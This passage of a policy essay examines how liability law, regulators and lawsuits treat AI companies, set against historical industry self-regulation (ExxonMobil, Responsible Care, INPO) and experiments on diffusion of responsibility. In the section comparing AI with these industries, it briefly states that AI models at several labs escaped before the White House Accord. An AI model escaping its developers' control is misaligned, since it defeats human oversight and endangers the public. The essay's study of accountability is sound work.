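The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software. The old directive dates from 1985, when almost nobody would have thought of software as a product. The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state has to write them into its own law.

Under the revised directive, the manufacturer of a defective product is liable for the harm it causes, and so is the maker of a defective component that the manufacturer built into the product. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer too. If more than one company is liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. A company can't reduce its liability by pointing to a third party who also contributed to the harm, although the victim's own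 fault can reduce it.

For the injured passer-by, this is close to the joint and several rule in the table. If a defect in the lab's model caused her injury, the lab could owe her full compensation, even though the deployer was insolvent and the user had behaved badly. The lab also couldn't exclude this liability by contract.

The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence if a victim presents a plausible case, and presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The company may try to rebut these presumptions. They directly address the "nobody's fault" environment in AI supply chains.

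Still, the directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of private data. Someone who lost money after following a chatbot's bad financial advice could not claim under it, nor could someone a hiring system had treated unfairly. It also doesn't treat information by itself as a product, so companies may argue that a dangerous answer is merely information. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence depends on what anyone could have known, so a lab that never looked for a defect could not rely on its own ignorance.

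In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on national laws, which differ across the 27 member states.

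The customers whose addresses leaked from the furniture retailer's chatbot could claim under EU data-protection law without relying on either directive. Under that law, each company responsible for the same unlawful use of personal data can be liable for the entire damage.

### When safety claims become evidence

A company's statements can also increase its legal risk. Consumer protection laws ban deceptive claims about products, and a state can usually enforce these laws without proving that the deception injured any particular person. This avoids much of the problem of many hands, because OpenAI alone decides what it tells customers about ChatGPT, even though dozens of parties may contribute to an accident.

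On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in a court of their own state. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and that they mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that harmful products were safe. The states cite OpenAI's pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research, which they say it did not fulfil, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. They argue that whistleblowers had given the company good reason to know about the dangers.

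The states suing OpenAI treat the harms as foreseeable and accuse the company of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* uses Arizona's suit as a guide to the legal theories. Arizona alleges that OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers and human oversight, and hid design features that make users dependent. It also alleges unfair practices, such as selling an addictive product without adequate testing. Arkansas adds older kinds of claim, including negligence and defective design.

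The states want civil penalties, the deletion of data, and court orders that could stop OpenAI's advanced testing until it has specific safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young users and that no system could be perfect. It also wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company", as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Industry-wide rules may be good policy, but they don't answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own product.

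These suits are at an early stage, and their claims remain allegations. Texas filed a similar suit in October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The suits may move slowly, as Florida's, the oldest of the state suits, shows. OpenAI has been fighting to keep it away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

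The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating similar questions at OpenAI and Anthropic, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* on 30 September. Two weeks later, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency had subpoenaed both companies. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages, Zweifel-Keegan notes, and asked for marketing materials as well as documents about security incidents and safeguards. Investigators can use these to compare what a company promised with what its staff knew. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The FTC has not announced charges against either company.

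On 12 November four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco, seeking a court order but no damages. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* describes the case as a bid to block the companies' development of AI models. Unlike the states, the groups rely mainly on company statements they accept as true. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly", along with warnings from Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and says the companies "are not wrong". The groups use these warnings to argue that the companies know their systems are dangerous and can't reliably control them.

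By suing five leading developers at once, the groups also get around the excuse that no lab can slow down alone. An order against all five would bind each lab's main American rivals, though not labs in China. The case is only a few weeks old, and the groups face serious obstacles. The California law they chose requires private plaintiffs to show that they themselves lost money or property because of the conduct they complain about, and a general risk to humanity doesn't meet that test. A judge may also think that a legislature should decide whether to stop AI development.

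VandeHei and Allen think AI companies' public warnings could seriously hurt them in ordinary lawsuits. A plaintiff has to show that harm was foreseeable, and a jury may award punitive damages against a company that knew of a danger and sold the product anyway. They expect the companies to argue that labs spoke openly about the dangers and worked hard to reduce them. A warning can support either side, depending on what the company did after giving it.

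The law may make company language vaguer, though. American courts usually treat vague praise or general good intentions as "puffery" that no reasonable customer relies on. A company can be sued over a claim such as "we monitor every test", which is easy to check, but "safety is a shared responsibility" is very hard to prove false. In the California suit, Bonta's office attacks OpenAI's assurances about secure test environments and robust monitoring, not its talk of community effort. VandeHei and Allen expect companies' lawyers to push for less candour. If the lawyers succeed, companies will publish fewer specific promises and more of the vague language that critics dislike.

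### What can stop a claim

A victim must usually prove causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. This can be difficult even in a simple case. If someone steals the identity of a customer whose address leaked from the retailer's chatbot, the thief may have used that leak or any of several earlier ones from other companies. If the claim is about a chatbot's advice, the customer may have no record of the conversation, and the developer may have replaced the model. American courts can make a company hand over its logs, but the customer first needs a lawyer willing to take the case.

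Contracts can limit what one company recovers from another. Suppose a retailer pays $1 million to customers whom its chatbot has injured, and the developer was 60% at fault. Without a contract limiting the claim, the retailer might recover $600,000 from the developer. If a contract caps the developer's liability at the past year's fees, and those were $40,000, the retailer bears the other $960,000. Courts generally enforce such limits between businesses, and a large developer can often insist on them. Terms that a customer has signed are therefore an important exception to the view that a company's words don't affect its liability.

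Users also agree to contracts, usually without reading them. The terms of use that OpenAI adopted in December 2024 limited its liability to $100 or a year's fees, whichever was more. They also barred users from bringing claims as a group and sent most disputes with American users to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge and jury. Judges don't always enforce such terms, particularly after a serious injury. But arbitration usually happens in private and creates no precedent, so a later user with the same complaint has to start again. Public enforcement is important partly because the attorneys general, like the injured passer-by, never agreed to any terms.

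The cost of suing also deters claims. If a chatbot's mistake about returns costs 100,000 customers $30 each, the total loss is $3 million, but it makes no sense for any one of them to hire a lawyer and a computer scientist to recover $30. Where customers can't sue as a group, the company will probably keep most of the money unless a regulator steps in. Even people with large claims may have to persist for years. The jury in the Tesla case reached its verdict more than six years after the crash.

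Most civil cases that survive the early stages end in a settlement. In August 2026, Meta ended a trial by agreeing to pay $18 billion and adopt new safety measures to settle claims by nearly every American state over social media's effects on young people. That is a serious consequence, but a settlement leaves the legal question undecided and binds only the company that signs it. Fortune reported that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, and that OpenAI is now making a similar appeal. Companies may well speak of a common duty more sincerely after they have paid for their own failure.

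Liability also has an upper limit, because a company can't pay more than it owns, can borrow and has insured. The nonprofits' lawyers quote Anthropic's warning, in its IPO filing, that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Once a possible harm exceeds everything a lab can pay, a harm ten times larger would add nothing to what the lab could lose in court. Damages would then be a weak reason for caution about the risks the companies describe as most serious. A judge could issue an order before the harm occurs, but would have to base it on a prediction.

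## What corporate social responsibility and earlier industry campaigns show

Judges decide claims against AI companies using rules that legislatures and earlier courts made. Companies try to influence those rules, often by promising to behave well before anyone compels them to. Oil companies, bottle makers, chemical manufacturers and nuclear operators all spoke of responsibility in this way long before AI companies did. Some used the language to avoid answering for harm, but at least one industry built a fairly strict system on it.

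### Corporate social responsibility

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) means that companies voluntarily commit to social aims beyond what the law requires. Its defenders point out that laws are often slow, and weak in many countries where large companies buy their goods. They also argue that voluntary standards can become binding. In 2011 the United Nations endorsed nonbinding principles under which companies should look for human-rights abuses in their supply chains. In 2017 France made a similar duty legally binding on its largest companies, and people harmed when a company neglects this duty can sue.

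CSR statements can also have unintended legal consequences. In letters and press releases in the 1990s, Nike defended its treatment of factory workers, and an activist sued it for false advertising. California's highest court let the case proceed in 2002, and Nike settled for $1.5 million.

The sociologist Ronen Shamir was much more critical. In *The Age of Responsibilization* (2008), he argued that governments increasingly invite companies to regulate themselves through guidelines and codes, instead of giving them orders as they once did. Companies accept moral duties as their own but then treat them as business decisions. For example, a firm looks after its workers because a scandal would hurt the brand.

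In Shamir's account, the company receives a duty, whereas a warning to check a chatbot's answers passes a duty from the company to its users. Both can happen together, when a company takes over the government's job of writing the rules and then writes rules that leave much of the work to its customers. In earlier work, Shamir observed that multinationals promoted voluntary codes while fighting lawsuits over human-rights abuses abroad. He thought the voluntary nature of CSR was what they most wanted to keep, though the French law shows that they can't always keep it.

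### Oil, bottles and the consumer

*Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) is the most detailed study of how a company moved responsibility onto its customers. Supran and Oreskes compared 180 documents about climate change from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, the company formed by their 1999 merger. These were 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed articles and 76 "advertorials", which are advertisements that look like opinion columns, from the *New York Times*. Supran and Oreskes used software to identify the words and topics that were unusually common in each group, then read the advertorials to see what causes and remedies the advertorials gave for climate change.

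Adjusted for length, "demand" appears about four times as often in the advertorials as in the internal documents, while "fossil fuel" appears about eight times as often in the internal documents. In a 1982 memo, Exxon staff acknowledged that the company's "major business" was connected to rising carbon dioxide. In public, the companies attributed emissions to people's need for energy and offered readers tips such as "Improve your gas mileage". A 2009 advertorial used wording close to what an AI company might use: "Everyone has a role to play – industry, governments, individuals."

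None of this required a false statement, as Supran and Oreskes note, because consumer demand is one cause of emissions. The same argument has worked in court. In 2018 a lawyer defending five oil companies against two California cities attributed emissions to "the way people are living their lives". The judge dismissed the case, asking whether it would be fair to ignore "our own responsibility in the use of fossil fuels". An appeals court set the dismissal aside in 2020 over a question of jurisdiction, but the episode still suggests that this kind of language can influence judges.

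Part of the difference in vocabulary comes from the type of document, since an advertisement will mention consumers more often than a chemist's memo does. The comparison also mixes two companies, because the internal documents were Exxon's and Mobil published many of the advertorials before the merger. But Supran and Oreskes found the same pattern in the merged company's own climate reports from 2002 to 2019, which largely removes the second objection.

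Their evidence that the language had an effect is weaker. One of their examples is Yale University, which refused in 2014 to sell its fossil-fuel investments because it saw consumption, not production, as the root of the problem. Yale could have reached that view without being influenced by the advertisements.

Supran and Oreskes write that other industries, including packaging and drinks companies, used language similar to ExxonMobil's. In 1953, the year Vermont banned the sale of beer in throwaway bottles, can and bottle makers helped found Keep America Beautiful, a charity that campaigned against litter. Its best-known advertisement, from 1971, showed an actor dressed as a Native American weeping over roadside rubbish, with the slogan "People start pollution. People can stop it." People do drop litter, but the drinks industry had chosen to replace refillable bottles with throwaway ones,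 and many of the companies behind the charity fought laws that would have required deposits.

Oregon passed a deposit law in the same year as the advertisement. Shoppers paid a few cents extra for each drink container, shops had to refund this deposit for returned empties, and distributors had to repay the shops. By 1979, drink containers had fallen from roughly 40% of Oregon's roadside litter to about 6%. The law arguably spread responsibility more widely than the advertisement did, because everyone who bought or sold a bottle had a task and a financial reason to do it.

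Voluntary promises can also lead a regulator not to intervene. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the presidential commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes such a case. American power companies offered a voluntary plan for managing toxic coal ash, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating the ash. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of it.

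### Responsible Care

Chemical companies did more than advertise. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans' opinion of the whole industry sank. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme its members had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

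Companies had wide discretion over how to follow the codes. Each had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but chose its own target and could meet the requirement by using less office paper. They assessed their own progress and reported it to the association every year. A decade later the association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

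*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used a federal register of toxic emissions to test whether the programme reduced pollution. The sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. They scored each plant on the gap between its actual and expected emissions, so that large plants would not score worse merely because of their size.

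Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. When King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, but this test was weak because few companies joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look worse. The results provide no evidence that membership reduced pollution, and only modest evidence that it slowed improvement.

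King and Lenox suggest that the programme could hide poor conduct. If outsiders can't tell careful members from careless ones, a careless company can improve its reputation simply by joining. The trade association also had an odd incentive, because the most direct threat to its members was the industry's bad reputation, and an association can repair that by changing public opinion without changing its members' emissions.

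Later research mostly supports the finding on pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Because companies choose whether to join, the researchers used information such as the characteristics of a company's other plants to separate the programme's effect from differences between members and non-members. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

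The same two researchers got a very different result for serious accidents, meaning those that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* estimated that membership cut such accidents by roughly two-thirds. Serious accidents are rare, so the exact figure deserves some caution. But the contrast makes sense if companies put more pressure on one another over failures that could embarrass them all, such as an explosion that makes the national news, than over less visible ones, such as a plant that emits slightly too much every day.

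Criticism also changed the programme. When Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* reported on the research in 2002, an industry spokesman replied that the association had replaced its old codes and added outside checks for security. From 2005 every member had to obtain independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The findings of King and Lenox, and those of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, cover the period before that change, so they are evidence about a voluntary code without outside inspection. The present programme may work better.

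### The nuclear operators

The nuclear industry is the best example of companies giving joint responsibility some force. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at their own plants. They did so largely to protect themselves, since they had realised that one operator's accident could ruin them all. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main history of the institute, refers to this shared exposure.

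*Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO worked around 2011, when 26 companies ran 104 reactors. About 20 people inspected each site every two years, and a full inspection took five to six weeks. A third of the team were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for a year or two, and the rest came from other power companies for that one visit.

INPO then gave the site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives privately and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting, and a 5 meant a shutdown. The companies' jointly owned insurer also considered the grades when it set premiums, and it expected its policyholders to belong to INPO.

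A public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), backed up INPO's oversight with its power to close a plant. King and Lenox report that Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In the 1980s INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The company responded poorly, and the NRC ordered a shutdown. When the company submitted a plan for restarting the plant, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

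INPO's effect is harder to measure than Responsible Care's. Emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation fell a great deal after 1979, but the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Both INPO and the NRC also failed to catch corrosion in time at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

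A strong industry body can also make the regulator too relaxed. The watchdog group POGO raised this concern in the 1990s in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, which reported that the NRC had not verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators claimed to have made. The issue has returned. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, as saying that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections.

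### What separated the cases

The table compares the four cases on the features that seem to have mattered most.

| Case | Penalty for a company that fell short | Who inspected | Who saw each company's results | Regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil's advertorials | None | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| Anti-litter campaigns | None | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Expulsion, in theory | Each company itself | The trade association | None that enforced the codes |
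| INPO | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance, a shutdown | INPO staff and people from other operators | Other chief executives and the insurer | The NRC |

Penalties and inspection clearly separate INPO from the rest. The role of publication is more surprising, because INPO kept its grades secret from the public, while anyone could look up a chemical plant's emissions in the federal register. King and Lenox used the register to expose the programme's weakness, but it did not make members clean up faster than non-members. INPO's secret grades seem to have been more effective because the people who saw them understood them and could act on them.

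This fits King and Lenox's suggestion that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". INPO's inspectors worked in the industry, but not for the company they inspected. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King says that successful programmes also have a forum where members can revise the rules.

Shared financial exposure was not enough to make American nuclear operators police one another. From 1975, the law required every operator to help pay for a major accident at any plant, but Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that operators created no effective body to do this until after the Three Mile Island accident.

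A standard-setter can also have a conflict of interest. The oil spill commission found that the American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling while lobbying against regulation. An industry representative told the commission that the standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator".

These four cases can't show how often voluntary schemes succeed, because there are so few of them and all are well known for something that went conspicuously right or wrong. Research on voluntary pollution programmes is also divided (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Still, INPO shows that companies can share responsibility without losing accountability, and Responsible Care shows that detailed written duties may achieve little if nobody checks them.

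### How AI compares

AI companies are under the kind of pressure that produced these schemes. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes emerged in industries that the public and government saw as untrustworthy or unsafe. Trout expects a disaster at one AI lab to damage every lab's reputation, much as Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power's. The White House Accord is some evidence for this, since it came after models at several labs escaped.

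The Accord appears stronger than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program was in the 1990s, because it requires an outside auditor. But that auditor reports only to the company's own board, so a lab with a bad audit doesn't have to explain it to its rivals. INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, gave each plant's grade to the heads of all the other power companies. The Accord also sets no penalty, and the government's task force has given only a vague warning. AI therefore has no clear equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, although state attorneys general have begun to act.

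The leading labs could copy some parts of INPO's system more easily than others. There are only a few of them, and peer pressure tends to work better in small groups. But they compete with each other, while most power companies in the 1980s had a local monopoly and could lend an engineer to an operator three states away without losing customers. A lab that lent its best safety researchers to a competitor might help that competitor win customers, and inspectors from rival labs would see valuable secrets. Antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, could also be an obstacle.

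INPO could also compare similar reactors using measures such as radiation exposure and unplanned shutdowns. Inspectors of AI systems would have few measures that experts trust as much.

ExxonMobil's scientists were frank in private about the danger of burning fossil fuels, while the company played it down in public. The heads of the leading AI labs, by contrast, warn publicly that their own products could cause a catastrophe. Anyone who argues that AI companies are repeating ExxonMobil's strategy when they call safety a "shared responsibility" has to explain why those companies would publicize the danger.

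One possible explanation is that warnings can also protect a company. Supran and Oreskes describe how tobacco companies spoke of the "risk" of smoking, which stopped short of admitting that cigarettes kill but let the companies argue later that smokers had known what they were doing. An AI company might try a similar defence against a user, but it would work badly against a bystander, who never chose to take the risk. The comparison with tobacco is also rather strained, because the labs' warnings are far blunter than anything in ExxonMobil's advertorials.

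Some AI companies also ask for binding rules, as OpenAI's Chris Lehane has done. ExxonMobil, by contrast, used advertorials to urge voluntary measures, and the American Petroleum Institute spent years opposing a stricter safety system for offshore drilling. If the AI companies' requests lead to a regulator with real powers, the companies will have helped create something Responsible Care lacked. But a company can support regulation in general and oppose each particular bill, so its conduct when a legislature is about to vote is better evidence of its position than its requests are.

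The history can't tell us what AI companies intend. Historians learned what Exxon knew only from internal documents that became public decades later.

Scholars who compare AI with these industries directly mostly agree that voluntary commitments need outside support. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and influential paper, concluded that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough for the most advanced models, though it might help build the infrastructure for formal rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four kinds of governance for models in use and ranks industry self-regulation as the weakest. That ranking follows partly from the paper's definition of self-regulation, which excludes any scheme with an independent certifier and so would probably exclude an AI version of INPO.

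*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines. Critics object that nuclear weapons involve central control, clear physical limits and distinct catastrophic events, none of which apply to AI. The paper replies that its comparison is with power stations, not weapons. This only partly answers the objection, because a reactor also stays in one place and has recognisable accidents. The comparison with INPO is most useful for sudden disasters at a few large labs. Gradual harms, such as dependence on chatbots or unfair hiring systems, look more like the routine pollution that Responsible Care failed to reduce.

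Trout makes the most specific proposal, which is to require AI labs to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a company they own together. That company would inspect the labs and set their premiums. Trout works for a firm that insures AI, although the firm did not fund the research. The closest existing body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on safety together. In Trout's view, it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

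Even INPO has trouble getting newcomers to join. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. One start-up said it was too early to commit. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO itself, according to Nuclear News's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). The reactor start-ups still need a licence from the NRC before they can sell electricity, but a new AI developer can release a powerful model for anyone to download without joining any industry body. Any resulting damage to the industry's reputation would fall mostly on companies that had joined one.

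## Whether the language changes whom people blame and how carefully they act

Critics of shared-responsibility rhetoric think it leads the public to blame a company less, and that a company expecting less blame takes less care. Historians can show that ExxonMobil's advertisements focused on consumers, but not whether readers blamed the company less as a result. The rhetoric might also affect a company's own staff, if people who hear that safety is everyone's job assume that somebody else is doing it. Psychologists and economists have tested several parts of this argument, though mostly on students and almost never with AI.

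### Acting less when others could act

Psychologists use "diffusion of responsibility" for people's tendency to feel less responsible, or do less, when others could also act. The classic experiment is in Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). It was prompted by the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. A newspaper reported that 38 neighbours had watched without helping, though this account later turned out to be badly exaggerated. Darley and Latané suspected that each neighbour had held back because others were there, rather than out of apathy, as commentators had claimed.

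Darley and Latané recruited 72 students for what they called a discussion of college life. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom, and all the other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned being prone to seizures, and on their second turn began to choke and beg for help. The student could not find out what the other listeners were doing. Darley and Latané varied how many others the student believed were listening, and timed how long the student took to go for help.

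| Who the student thought was listening | Students tested | Went for help before the voice cut out | Average time | Chance that at least one listener would have gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the student | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| The student and one other | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| The student and four others | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies Darley and Latané's formula. If each of n listeners acts independently with probability P, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. For five listeners at 31% each, that is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. So each student was far less likely to act in a large group, but the victim's chance of getting help before the voice cut out was about the same. Help would have taken longer to come from a large group, though. After 45 seconds, a lone listener would have gone for help about half the time, while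 no one in a group of five would have gone.

The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Students in the larger groups also told the researchers that the other listeners hadn't affected what they did, but the results contradict this. Engineers probably couldn't reliably report whether a slogan makes them less careful either.

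Evidence from real emergencies looks more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?* (2020), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten, and somebody was more likely to step in when more people were present. PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10 public conflicts* cautions that the researchers counted even a calming touch as intervention, and that the footage came from nightlife areas where some bystanders had probably been drinking.

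The footage is consistent with the seizure experiment, because a crowd can be more likely to include someone who helps even if each person in it is less likely to help. People on a street can also see whether anyone else has stepped in. An engineer who notices an odd test result is often in a position more like that of the student on the intercom, because the engineer doesn't know whether someone at another company has already reported it. A delay in reporting also matters if the model goes on sale in the meantime.

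Neither study varied what anyone said about responsibility. Darley and Latané suggested that people in a group expect less blame for doing nothing, but they did not measure blame.

### When one choice seems to make no difference

A choice is "pivotal" if the outcome depends on it. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether people behave worse when they doubt that theirs is. They offered 124 people a choice between saving a healthy mouse and getting €10 for having it gassed, after showing them a video of the gassing. Another 128 people made the choice in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each person who took the money got €10, and if even one did, all eight mice died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed, but the participants learned this only afterwards.)

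Among people choosing alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups, and every group killed its mice. Chance could just about explain a difference of that size, but Falk and colleagues found a larger one in a second experiment. This time people could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer, and a group's €120 donation went through only if all eight members gave up their money. Of the 121 people choosing alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of the 120 people in groups, and no group donated. When people chose again, the share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups but hardly changed among those choosing alone.

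Falk and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Let c be how bad a person would feel about the harm, measured against the pleasure of getting €10, and let p be their estimate of the chance that their choice is pivotal, meaning that refusing the money would prevent the harm. Someone who cares about consequences takes the money if p × c is no more than 1. A person with a c of 3 refuses when alone, because p is 1, but takes the money in a group if they think there is only a 25% chance that everyone else will refuse, since 0.25 × 3 is less than 1.

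The participants' own estimates fit this model well. People who thought they were unlikely to be pivotal took the money much more often, although about 18% of those who were sure they made no difference still refused. In another version, 240 people chose in turn and could see what earlier members of their group had done. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, about 95% of those who chose after them took the money too.

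When a company announces that nobody can make AI safe alone, it is in effect telling its staff that p, their chance of being pivotal, is low. If they believe it, the model predicts that some will take risks they would have refused if the outcome had been entirely up to them. The statement can have this effect even if it is true. Participants greatly overestimated their chance of being pivotal, which was actually about 0.2% in the charity groups. Telling them the truth would probably have made them more selfish.

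That fits a race between labs, where one careless release can cause the harm whatever the others do, but it fits an ordinary product much less well. A developer that skips a test for leaks of personal data may be the only party that could have run it, and a statement about the industry doesn't change that. Falk and colleagues also changed the rules of the game between their groups, a much stronger intervention than changing a sentence on a website.

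### Whom people punish for a delegated choice

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured blame by letting people spend points to punish others. They put students in groups of four. The first player could divide 20 points equally (5 each) or unfairly (9 each for himself and the second player, 1 each for the other two), or let the second player decide. One of the other two could then spend 1 point to take up to 7 points away from the other players.

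The main version had 144 participants. In one variant, the first player could delegate to a die instead of a person, with a known 40% chance of an unfair result. In another, he could choose the fair split or delegate, but could not choose the unfair split himself. The table gives the average punishment when the outcome was unfair.

| Who made the unfair choice | Points taken from the first player | Points taken from the second player |
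|---|---|---|
| The first player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| The second player, when the first could only be fair or delegate | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Delegating cut the first player's punishment by more than two-thirds, and the students anticipated this. The share of first players who delegated rose from 17% when nobody could punish to 56% when somebody could. With punishment possible, those who delegated earned more on average than those who made either choice themselves. In a further group that played ten rounds, delegation became more common over time, and the punishers never learned to target the player who had delegated.

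Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people assign responsibility according to how much each player raised the probability of the bad outcome. Given how often students chose each option, an unfair split had about a 39% chance at the start of the game and a 40% chance once the first player had delegated. The second player then raised it from 40% to 100% by choosing the unfair split, so by this measure he bore nearly all the responsibility. The punishers were a bit harsher on the first player than this measure implies, taking about a quarter of the pair's lost points from him.

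When punishment was possible, allowing delegation barely changed how often groups ended up with an equal split, which was 63% of the time without delegation and 61% with it. When delegation was allowed but punishment wasn't, only 20% of groups did. The first player escaped most of the blame by delegating, but someone still had to expect blame, and that seems to have been enough to keep most groups fair. Delegation is more worrying when the first company avoids blame and nobody else is blamed instead.

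Blame can also fall on someone who could not have prevented the outcome. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that a first player can shift blame by passing the decision to a second player, even when the second player can choose only between two unfair outcomes. People punished such intermediaries more than they did when the first player had made an unfair choice directly. A retailer that can switch a chatbot on or off but can't fix the model behind it might be in a similar position.

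In all these games, the first player gave up the decision, and everyone knew who had made it. A company that calls safety a joint task but keeps control of its model has not given up any decisions. The results are therefore better evidence about contracts and supply chains than about the effect of calling safety a shared responsibility.

### Small remedies and support for large ones

Research on climate policy bears more directly on the effect of language. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) distinguish between treating a social problem as a matter of individual behaviour (the "i-frame") and as a matter of rules and institutions (the "s-frame"). They argue that attention to the i-frame draws support away from the s-frame. One reason they give is that people treat responsibility as divisible, so assigning more to one party leaves less for another. If that is right,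 a statement that gives users a share of the responsibility for AI safety would lead people to assign less to the developer.

Their most direct evidence is a set of six experiments from 2019, which Loewenstein helped to run. In one, 201 people decided whether to introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. When the tax was the only option, 70% supported it. When they could also put households on a renewable-energy plan by default, a mild policy known as a "nudge", support for the tax fell to 55%. A nudge about pensions did not reduce support for the tax, so people weren't just reluctant to adopt two policies.

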